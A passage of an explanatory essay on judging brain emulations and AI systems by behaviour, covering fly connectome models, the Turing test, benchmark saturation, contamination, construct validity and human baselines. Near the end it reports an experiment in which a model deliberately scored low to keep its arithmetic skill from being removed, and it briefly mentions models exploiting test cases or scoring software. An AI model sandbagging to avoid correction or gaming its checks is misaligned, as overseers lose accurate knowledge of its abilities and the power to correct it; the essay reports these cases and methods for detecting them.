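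Other critics objected to the word "uploaded". The philosopher Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics thinks nobody should speak of an uploaded animal, because Eon's goal is to emulate a brain, not the rest of the animal. It is also unclear which animal Eon would have uploaded, because the wiring came from one fly, the body came from a scan of another, and the walking controllers were trained on recordings of fly behaviour.

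Some of Eon's people shared these doubts. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and a private adviser to Eon, said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Philip Shiu, who built the brain model and is Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy". He would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon wrote that nobody should yet take the results as proof that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. It said its model mostly lacks things that change how a real fly responds, such as hunger, learning, hormones and mating.

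Andregg stood by the claim when The Verge asked him about it. He conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica, but said that uploading isn't "a binary concept" and comes in different levels. It is reasonable to treat fidelity as a matter of degree, but a claim should then specify the degree, and "we've uploaded a fruit fly" doesn't. If any model with real wiring counts as a low-level upload, Shiu's model was already one in 2024, before it had a body. Andregg also told The Verge that he and his collaborators think the fly is conscious in a limited sense because it can smell, see and taste, although his company had just described the fly's vision as decorative.

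### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group posted an experiment testing whether realistic movement is evidence of a realistic brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a virtual fly the brain of a worm. They had started the project in December 2025 and hurried to finish it after seeing the video.

The brain is a model of the *C. elegans* nervous system, with its 302 neurons and the known synapses between them. Most worm neurons don't fire spikes, so each model neuron has an activity level that rises and falls smoothly. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses, and its sign depends on the neurotransmitter.

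The body is a virtual fly with 148 sensors that report the positions and movements of its joints. A worm has no legs and therefore no neurons for sensing them. The team simply sent random mixtures of the 148 readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, whether those neurons normally respond to touch, chemicals or something else. At the other end, a decoder turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators that move the fly's legs. The whole model is roughly

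input to the worm = P·tanh(b)
change in the worm's activity = F(W, activity, input)
leg commands = D(activity of motor neurons)

where b is the list of 148 readings, scaled to a common range, and tanh squashes extreme values. P is a table of random numbers and W contains the worm's connections. Both stayed fixed. The team trained only D, a neural network that compresses the motor activity to 16 numbers and then expands those into leg commands.

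Researchers trained the virtual fly by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many adjustments to a neural network and keeps those that earn more reward. The reward depended on how closely the virtual legs followed recordings of real flies walking.

The resulting fly walked realistically, with natural joint angles and leg coordination. Brunton and colleagues call the result "biologically meaningless". Worms move by wriggling, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. Nobody could learn how flies walk from the activity of this worm's neurons, although a video of that activity beside the walking fly would look as impressive as Eon's.

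Bayes' rule shows why this undermines the inference from behaviour to mechanism. For somebody who sees a model walk,

odds that its mechanism is right = odds beforehand × P(walks | right mechanism) / P(walks | wrong mechanism).

If 95% of models with the right mechanism walk well after training, but so do 90% of models with a wrong one, seeing a model walk well should raise an undecided observer's confidence that its mechanism is right from 50% to only 51%. In Shiu's test with shuffled weights, MN9 responded in every run with the real weights and in one of 100 runs with shuffled ones. An observer who started out undecided about which network was running, and saw MN9 respond, could be about 99% sure that it was the real one. The response of one neuron, though much less impressive to watch than a walking fly, is therefore far better evidence about the wiring.

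The worm experiment doesn't replicate Eon's system. Eon used a fly's wiring, sent each stimulus to neurons that plausibly respond to it, and read the outputs of neurons with known roles. The Transmitter reported that Eon also joined its parts by deep reinforcement learning, but Eon wrote in its post that it chose the mappings by hand and used controllers trained to imitate flies. The two systems can therefore fail in different ways. Both have a trained component that can produce good walking whether or not the brain model is realistic.

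### The missing controls

The journal eLife published the unrevised paper in August 2026 with an editorial assessment and three anonymous reviews. The editors called the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods.

Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network would work as well as the worm's connectome, because all the learning happens in the decoder, but they did not test this. The first reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked them to replace the connectome with a random network, shuffle its connections, or substitute some other simple system. The reviewer agreed that Eon's claims deserved a challenge but warned the team against a "similar trap of non-rigorous sensationalism". The request is fair because a paper about careless inference should test its own main explanation.

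The other two reviewers doubted that the model was entirely meaningless. Walking and a worm's wriggling are both rhythmic, so the worm's connections may have supplied a useful rhythm that the decoder converted into steps. Neural circuits in flies are also thought to generate a basic rhythm for walking. If the worm's connections did supply the rhythm, the network might do much worse at a task that isn't rhythmic, such as finding its way by sight. Brunton and colleagues instead suggest that the worm's neurons were rhythmic because the stepping legs sent them rhythmic signals. Running the decoder on the body's signals without the worm's network would help to decide between these explanations.

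Neither criticism makes it safe to infer a fly-like brain from fly-like walking. Even if the worm's rhythm helped, wiring that was not a fly's still produced a walk that looked like a fly's. This one counterexample shows that the inference can fail, but not how often or for which behaviours. The missing controls would help answer both questions.

The third reviewer also asked how the team would have recognized a useless model if they hadn't known from the start that the brain was wrong. If they had used a fly's connectome with sensible inputs and got the same walk, they couldn't have told from the video whether the model was useless. They would have had to compare the activity inside the model with recordings from flies, or silence some neurons in both and compare the effects.

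### What real fly wiring adds

A group at Tsinghua University did run controls with shuffled and random wiring, on a model built from a fly's connectome. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, call it FlyGM. Every neuron in the model has a state of 32 numbers. At each step, it adds up the states of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by the number of synapses, and a small neural network computes its new state:

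new state of neuron v = f(weighted sum of inputs to v, η_v).

The function f is the same for every neuron. The values in η_v stand for properties that the connectome doesn't show, such as how excitable the cell is. The synapse weights stay fixed, but training sets f, η_v, an encoder for the senses and a decoder for the muscles. The model first learned to imitate a conventional neural network controller that could already walk, and then improved by reinforcement learning.

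The team put three other networks through the same training. The first had the fly's connections shuffled, but each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. The second was a random graph with the same number of neurons and connections as the fly's network. The third was a conventional network with more adjustable parameters than FlyGM. The table gives the average angle error in degrees, which measures how far the virtual fly deviated from its intended orientation.

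| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fly wiring (FlyGM) | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Shuffled wiring | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random graph | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Conventional network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The real wiring had the smallest error in every condition. Shuffling it raised the error by 39% to 63%, and the random graph lost control completely on the sharp turn. FlyGM also learned faster. A random network therefore did not do equally well in this setting, but FlyGM is a different model from Brunton's, so the result doesn't show what would happen in hers.

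The comparison was not quite even, because the shuffled and random networks had connections of equal strength, while FlyGM's were set by synapse counts. Jin and colleagues checked this by giving FlyGM equal strengths. It still beat the other networks, so the wiring pattern itself seems to help.

It is less clear why the connectome helps. Jin and colleagues credit its "wiring specificity", but shuffling the connections removes much more than the circuits a fly uses to walk. It also breaks the symmetry between the left and right sides of the brain and changes how many steps separate sensory neurons from output neurons. An artificial network with those general features might do as well as the real one.

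Several details suggest that FlyGM doesn't walk the way a fly does. The encoder reduces 1,253 sensory values to 32 numbers and sends the same 32 to every sensory neuron, so a taste neuron gets the same information as one that senses a leg. The connectome has no nerve cord, so the decoder also has to do the nerve cord's job. FlyGM also treats glutamate as an excitatory signal, a change that made Shiu and colleagues' model clearly less accurate. FlyGM still walked well, and so did the version with equal strengths, which had no information about neurotransmitters. Training can evidently compensate for errors that would matter a great deal in a fly.

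| | Eon's fly | Digital sphinx | FlyGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Fly | Worm | Fly |
| Input | Selected neurons for each stimulus | Random mixtures of body signals | The same learned summary for every sensory neuron |
| Output | A few selected neurons | The worm's motor neurons | All the brain's output neurons |
| What training adjusted | The controllers | The decoder | Encoder, decoder and properties of the neurons |
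| Comparison networks | None reported | None | Shuffled, random and conventional |

FlyGM's results support the engineering claim that fly wiring is a good starting point for a program that controls a fly's body. They also show how much the choice of measure matters. Both the real network and the shuffled one would pass a test of whether the fly walks, but they differ when researchers measure the errors and make the task harder.

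Newer connectomes fill one gap in these models. In 2026 the Janelia Research Campus and Google released a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord. Modellers can now try to trace signals from the brain to the motor neurons and rely less on a controller that can already walk. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of the virtual brain playing Doom, working in Minecraft and controlling a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the source code behind such videos and concluded that most of those he could check did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement.

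In the game Beat Saber, the player slices blocks in time to music. The video's maker said the program had trained on one song, made little use of what the fly saw, and failed on other songs. Trying a second song takes little effort, and it revealed more than the original video did.

### The Turing test

The best-known test of a machine also relies on behaviour that resembles the original. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and offered the game in its place. The game is a better test than a video because the judge can choose what to ask.

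Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the game in this form for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment twice, once with students and once with people recruited online. A program that judges can't tell from a person would win about half the time. Some programs had instructions to play a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

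| Program | Instructions | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Play the character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | No character | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No character | 21% |

ELIZA is a program from the 1960s that picks out keywords and turns the user's sentences into questions. It served as a control, like the shuffled networks in the fly studies. Because judges usually recognized it, Jones and Bergen could rule out that they were guessing.

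GPT-4.5 passed by this standard, and judges picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real people. The score measures what judges believe, and they can be wrong about how people write, so a higher score doesn't make GPT-4.5 more humanlike than a person. In an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges talked to one partner at a time and took real people for human only 67% of the time.

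GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when instructed to play a character and 36% without one, so the result depends on the instructions as well as the model. Much like the walking controller in Eon's fly, the character supplied a style that viewers associate with the original.

The scores are also a poor measure of general intelligence, because they depend heavily on tone and on how well a program hides what it is. A program that answers every question instantly and correctly is easy to identify as a machine. Without a character to play, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although only GPT-4o could write programs and explain physics.

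The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument against inferring a mechanism from conversation. In 1981 he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass the Turing test by looking up its answers, without understanding them. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many conversations to store. A program that handles unexpected questions must therefore be doing something more general than looking up whole conversations, but the transcript doesn't show what it is doing.

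People judge one another's minds largely by behaviour, and Turing used this to defend his test. But they also know that other people have the same kind of brain and grew up in a similar way, so they can reasonably infer similar causes from similar words. A language model lacks this shared background, so the inference has to rest on its words alone.

A claim about behaviour needs no such inference. Jones and Bergen showed that in 2025 a program could pass for a person in a five-minute text chat with people who were trying to catch it. Whether users of a dating site can recognize chatbots is almost exactly the same question.

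## Benchmark scores and saturation

Most claims that an AI system has reached human level now rest on benchmarks. Unlike a Turing test, a benchmark has the same questions for every system, so anyone can compare scores from year to year. Scores have risen quickly. In July 2025 Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

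A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates the best systems. Saturation does not by itself show that those systems have the ability the benchmark is named after.

### What a score near the ceiling can mean

There are five common explanations for a very high score, and several can be true of the same test.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
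|---|---|---|
| The system has the ability | Give it new questions, and other tasks that need the same ability | It does about as well on them |
| The test is too easy or too narrow | Give harder or more varied tasks | Scores fall and spread out again |
| Answers leaked into the training data | Write new questions by the same method after training has ended | Systems that could have seen the old questions do worse on the new ones, and other systems don't |
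| Shortcuts work | Take away information that a proper solution needs, or change the question so that the shortcut gives a wrong answer | The score survives the first change or collapses after the second |
| The questions that systems still miss have wrong official answers | Ask experts to mark those questions again | The experts agree with the systems |

Leakage is usually called contamination. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes its simplest form, in which the solution is in the training data and the model reproduces it without deriving it. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI looked for contamination in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, by writing more than a thousand new problems in the same style. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models did about equally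 well on both. The comparison between models matters because a drop in scores could also mean that the new questions are harder, as the new photographs in the rebuilt ImageNet test probably were.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) mentions crude shortcuts, described by the testing organization METR, in which models exploited the visible test cases or the scoring software without doing the intended task.

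If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on a share e of the questions, someone who answers every question correctly scores only 1 − e. With 6% errors, that score is 94%, so a system that scores 97% must be matching some of the wrong answers. That suggests it has seen the key or makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. One benchmark can have several of these faults. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rejected some working solutions, and that scores on it increasingly reflected whether models had seen the software in training.

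### The reading test of 2018

SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University, has over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of words from the passage. In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba matched an official answer exactly on 82.65% and 82.44% of the test questions, compared with 82.30% for people. Newsweek ran a headline saying that robots could now read better than humans.

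The people were crowd workers, and their score measured how often one worker's answer exactly matched another's. Two readers who both understand a passage may mark slightly different stretches of text, such as "1066" and "in 1066". On a second measure, which gave credit for partial overlap, people still scored higher, at about 91% to 89%.

Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford had already tested for a shortcut in 2017 by adding to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage named John Elway. When they added that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a program changed its answer to Jeff Dean. The average score of 16 programs fell from 75% to 36%, while people's scores fell only from about 93% to 80%. Evidently the programs had relied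 heavily on finding words that resembled the question.

In June 2018 the Stanford group released a second version with over 50,000 questions that the passage doesn't answer, so a program also has to detect when there is no answer. A strong program that scored 86% on the original got 66% on the new version. The "superhuman" programs were therefore good at finding an answer that was certain to be in the passage, which is only part of reading. But other programs passed the human score on the second version within about a year. A follow-up test can refute a claim about the systems it was run on, but it provides little evidence about later systems.

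### How often benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks, chosen mainly from developers' own reports and from widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest that seems attainable. To measure this they compare the best score s₁ with the fifth-best score s₅, on a test of n questions:

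SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]²)

SE is a standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance alone. The index is near 1 if the gap between the models is small compared with SE, and near 0 if it is large. Akhtar and colleagues rate saturation as high when the index is 0.7 or more. By this rule, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

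The number 29 depends on an unusual choice in the formula. Statisticians would normally divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the top model scores 95% on 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 93%. SE is then 3.4 percentage points and the index is 0.70, just enough to count as saturated. Dividing by n would make SE ten times smaller and the index practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried dividing by n on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category, out of five. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than their claim that nearly half are saturated.

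Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference could easily be chance, although age remained a predictor in a model that included other features. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation includes the number of questions. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open answers. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to tell whether it helps. Tests written by experts were somewhat less saturated than others of the same age.

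The index doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling, so five models that all scored 3% on a very hard test would also get a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and admit that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. They also rightly separate saturation from human level, since models can pass the human score and still differ clearly from one another, or cluster well below it.

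*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that a saturated benchmark is often retired and replaced with a harder one. The replacement makes differences between models visible again, but it can inherit flaws in the definition or the choice of questions.

### What the makers of benchmarks check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of benchmarks that Branford and Kraft cite, shows how common such faults are. It started from 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences up to 2024 and narrowed them down to the 445 that introduced a new test of language models' abilities. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then answered a fixed list of questions about each.

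| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (share of the papers that give one) | 47.8% |
| All the questions come from data that was easy to get | 12.3% |
| Some of the questions do | another 27.0% |
| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| The paper uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
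| The paper compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| The paper offers some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

More than a fifth of the papers don't define the ability they set out to measure. In the rest, nearly half of the definitions are open to dispute, including that of "harmlessness".

Convenience sampling means using whatever questions are readily available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

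The 16% matters a good deal for claims about human level. Suppose a model gets 84% on a test of 250 questions and people get 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.84 × 0.16/250 + 0.80 × 0.20/250) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 points. A gap of four points is then well within what chance produces, yet "beats humans" would be a literally correct headline. And about two thirds of the papers have no human score at all, so a claim of human level on those benchmarks needs a comparison from somewhere else.

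These shares are approximate, because two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also does not cover benchmarks published since 2024.

### Do different tests measure different things?

A benchmark's paper describes what its makers intended it to measure. To find out what the scores actually measure, researchers can compare them with scores on other benchmarks. Scores on two reasoning tests should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). The made-up example below ranks five models from best to worst on three tests.

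| Model | Reasoning test 1 | Reasoning test 2 | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For the two reasoning tests, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That is good convergent evidence. But the knowledge test correlates 0.9 with the first reasoning test and 0.6 with the second, an average of 0.75. Somebody who saw only the correlations would have little reason to think that "reasoning" and "knowledge" were different abilities.

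Real benchmarks behave much like this. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then excluded four benchmarks that hardly separated the models and four with formatting problems. Tests of reasoning correlated about as strongly with tests of knowledge as with each other. Of the four abilities they compared, only summarization was clearly distinct from the rest. By contrast, safety tests with the same label, such as "bias", often correlated weakly or even negatively with each other. Desai and colleagues point out that this need not mean the tests are bad, since bias may be several different things.

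The way a test is scored also affected the results. In one analysis of the correlations between pairs of benchmarks, having the same format (such as multiple choice, or free answers marked by another language model) mattered about twice as much as testing the same concept.

Some individual benchmarks seem to be mislabeled. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. So when a developer reports a rising BBQ score as a fall in bias, the model may instead have become better at reasoning.

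Test scores can also correlate highly when the tests measure different abilities. Among schoolchildren, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, if newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, their scores on tests of quite different abilities will correlate. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this effect.

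*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, treats a model's number of parameters as the counterpart of a child's age. Kearns took the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks, which ranged from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size predicted. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains.

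He then looked for factors, unobserved quantities that would account for the correlations. An ordinary analysis found one dominant factor, with 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common, and it partly tracked size. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, is

transformed scores = L·(w log n) + error.

Here n is an AI model's number of parameters, w is how much size contributes to each capability, and L is how much each task depends on each capability. The transformation allows for guessing and for scores that level off near 0% and 100%. Fitting this statistical model gave three sizeable factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation.

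Transforming the scores seems to be the main reason a factor that mostly stood in for size disappeared, though Kearns credits his new model. When he transformed the scores and left size out, he got almost the same three shares, 41%, 37% and 14%. The model also had a smaller average error than an existing method when predicting scores on held-out tasks, 1.16 against 1.47. But it did better on only 12 of the 19 tasks, and a difference that large would often arise by chance (p = 0.64). Kearns makes a good case for separating size from ability, but he doesn't yet show that the three factors are real abilities.

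Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional tasks or jobs that need several steps with software tools, measure anything that ordinary tests miss. This question is closer to the definitions of AGI that refer to economically valuable work. Zhu used a leaderboard of leading models and adjusted for release date instead of size, because most of the models' sizes are secret. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of them economic.

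In the structural test, Zhu looked for a separate factor behind the four economic benchmarks and found none. A single factor dominated, and release date alone accounted for about half of its variation. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict it from the other 11. For the economic benchmarks, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation between models, and three factors accounted for 81%. Under the hypotheses Zhu had fixed in advance, the economic benchmarks failed the first test and passed the second.

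The pass is weak. The advantage of three factors reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data worse. The advantage was also slightly larger, on average, for the eight benchmarks that were not economic. The result is evidence that models differ in more than one way, but it gives no particular reason to believe that economic benchmarks measure economic ability. Showing that would require comparing the scores with how well the models do real jobs.

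The ranking of the best models can differ between fields, which a single number for general ability would hide. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split an index of many benchmarks by field. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath's hardest tier is a good case for trying the five explanations because scores on it rose so steeply. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, spending weeks on a small piece of research for each and turning the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. At launch, the tier had 50 problems, and AI systems had solved only three between them, relying on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might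 not solve some of the problems for decades.

Wrong answers in the key were a serious problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. The final count was higher after mathematicians checked the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43, two of them public. The 97.6% score is therefore 40 out of 41 private problems, and the test is not quite the same as the one behind the 5% score.

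The corrections explain only a small part of the rise. If the best model at launch had solved three problems and had also been right about all 12 that Epoch AI later corrected, it would still have scored only 15 out of 43, or 35%. Models also took part in the search for errors. They can easily flag a problem when their answer differs from the official one, but not when they make the same mistake as the problem's author, so any remaining errors probably favour the models.

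Leakage is harder to rule out. FrontierMath's problems are private, but OpenAI paid for their development and has exclusive access to some of them. Two results suggest that this access didn't produce the high scores. Claude Fable 5, made by a competitor without that access, scored 90.2%. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave GPT-6 Astra ten new problems. Thirty experts graded the anonymous solutions and judged seven of Astra's ten correct.

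First Proof also guards against shortcuts because it requires a written solution. FrontierMath requires only an answer and lets models run code, so a model can sometimes find the answer by numerical experiment without proving anything. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts but Astra's solution was quite close to his own, as henry reports. His comparison is direct evidence about Astra's method, though only for one problem.

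Tier 4 covers too narrow a range of difficulty, at least at the top, because AI systems reached its ceiling while they still had much room to improve. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the others solved none. No person had solved these problems either, so the low score doesn't place Astra below mathematicians. AI systems have also settled other open problems outside this set of 68.

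Ability is the best explanation for most of the rise in scores. By September 2026, a model could find the answers to nearly all of a set of research-level problems whose answers were known. Whether that is "human level" depends on which humans it is compared with. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, but almost no mathematician could solve problems from every field the test covers.

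### Scores that are too low

A score can also understate what a system can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzles in which the system has to work out unfamiliar rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure.

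Both numbers can be correct because they measure different things. The standard harness tests every model the same way, which makes it better for comparing models. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do with suitable equipment, provided that the adapter doesn't perform part of the task itself, as the trained walking controller did for Eon's fly.

Small details of the instructions can matter as much. Desai and colleagues, who gave models no worked examples, compared some of their rankings with those from an earlier study that gave a few. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation was only 0.25 on four where a free-form answer had to match the official one exactly, probably because models without examples gave answers in the wrong format.

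Tools and extra spending also raise scores. In First Proof's October test, Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that runs on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. A forecaster who had seen only the cheaper result would have underestimated what people could already do with Astra.

A model may also score low because it isn't trying. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI for deceptive behaviour, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a multiplication test after reading a file about how developers would use the result. It got 99% right when the file gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when the file warned that a score above 50% would lead the developers to remove its arithmetic skill. Testers can look for this by changing the apparent consequences of a test and comparing the scores, as Apollo did, or by training the model briefly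 on similar tasks with a reward for correct answers. These checks matter most where a rule restricts systems that score above some threshold, because developers then have a reason to accept a low score without looking further.

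## Side-by-side tests with people and animals

A benchmark score is evidence of human-level ability only when compared with a human score, which depends on who took the test. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% of them right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour on each question on average. A model that scored 50% would have been well above the non-experts and well below the experts. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models later reached 85% to 88% on a selected subset where experts average about 70%.

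### Which humans

An AI system can be compared with a crowd worker, an average adult, a specialist, the best specialist or a team, and the right choice depends on the claim. The crowd workers behind SQuAD's human score are a sensible comparison for a company that pays such workers to mark answers in text, but not for a claim about reading in general. A claim that AI can do a radiologist's work requires a comparison with radiologists. Comparing the AI with average adults would prove very little, because most adults can't read a scan.

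The best specialists are the right comparison when the question is whether an AI can do something that almost nobody can, such as solving a famous open problem. Teams are the right comparison when an organization normally does the work. For example, a hospital patient with a puzzling illness may see several specialists, so an AI that outperforms each doctor individually may not outperform them working together.

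### How researchers obtain a human score

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models and concluded that most were not rigorous or well documented enough to support claims of superhuman performance. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, say the common faults are samples that are small or chosen for convenience, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

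Wei's team also wrote a checklist that covers design, recruitment, testing, analysis and documentation. They recommend, among other things, that researchers give people and models the same questions, explain how they chose and paid participants, and publish enough detail for others to check the comparison.

Other researchers have written similar rules for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers should report the number of people tested, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three developers included some of the recommended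 details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests made up of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave a score without the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit for the people, and only one gave the screen resolution.

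The team then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks, reduced each to two answer choices, and varied how long people saw the image and whether they read the question before it. The table shows the results for the 100 people who took this test online.

| Image shown for | Question first shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 seconds | After the image | 66.9% |
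| 0.08 seconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| As long as the person wanted | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as the person wanted | Before the image | 81.0% |

Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people in the first row and six beat those in the last row. So whether seven of the models beat humans depended on details that most benchmark reports leave out.

Kang and colleagues recommend the conditions in the last row as the standard, because they are closest to how developers test models. But even these don't show the best that people can do. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is almost 99%, but people in the new study scored at most 61% on a sample of its questions. The researchers suspect that some details were too small to see on a screen of fixed size, where people couldn't zoom in. A model that outscores people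 under these conditions may do so only because it received the image in more detail.

People and models with equal scores can also make different mistakes. Each of the 20 models correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even under the conditions in the last row. Most of the questions that people got wrong and the stronger models got right came from three benchmarks with detailed or real-world images, while the models' own mistakes were spread over many kinds of question.

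### A worked example

Suppose 30 people take a test and average 78%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and an AI scores 82%. The standard error of the human average is 12/√30, or about 2.2 points, so the 95% interval for the average of the population they came from is

78 ± 1.96 × 2.2 ≈ 73.7 to 82.3.

The AI's score is just inside this interval. To compare the AI with individuals, use the standard deviation instead:

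(82 − 78)/12 ≈ 0.33.

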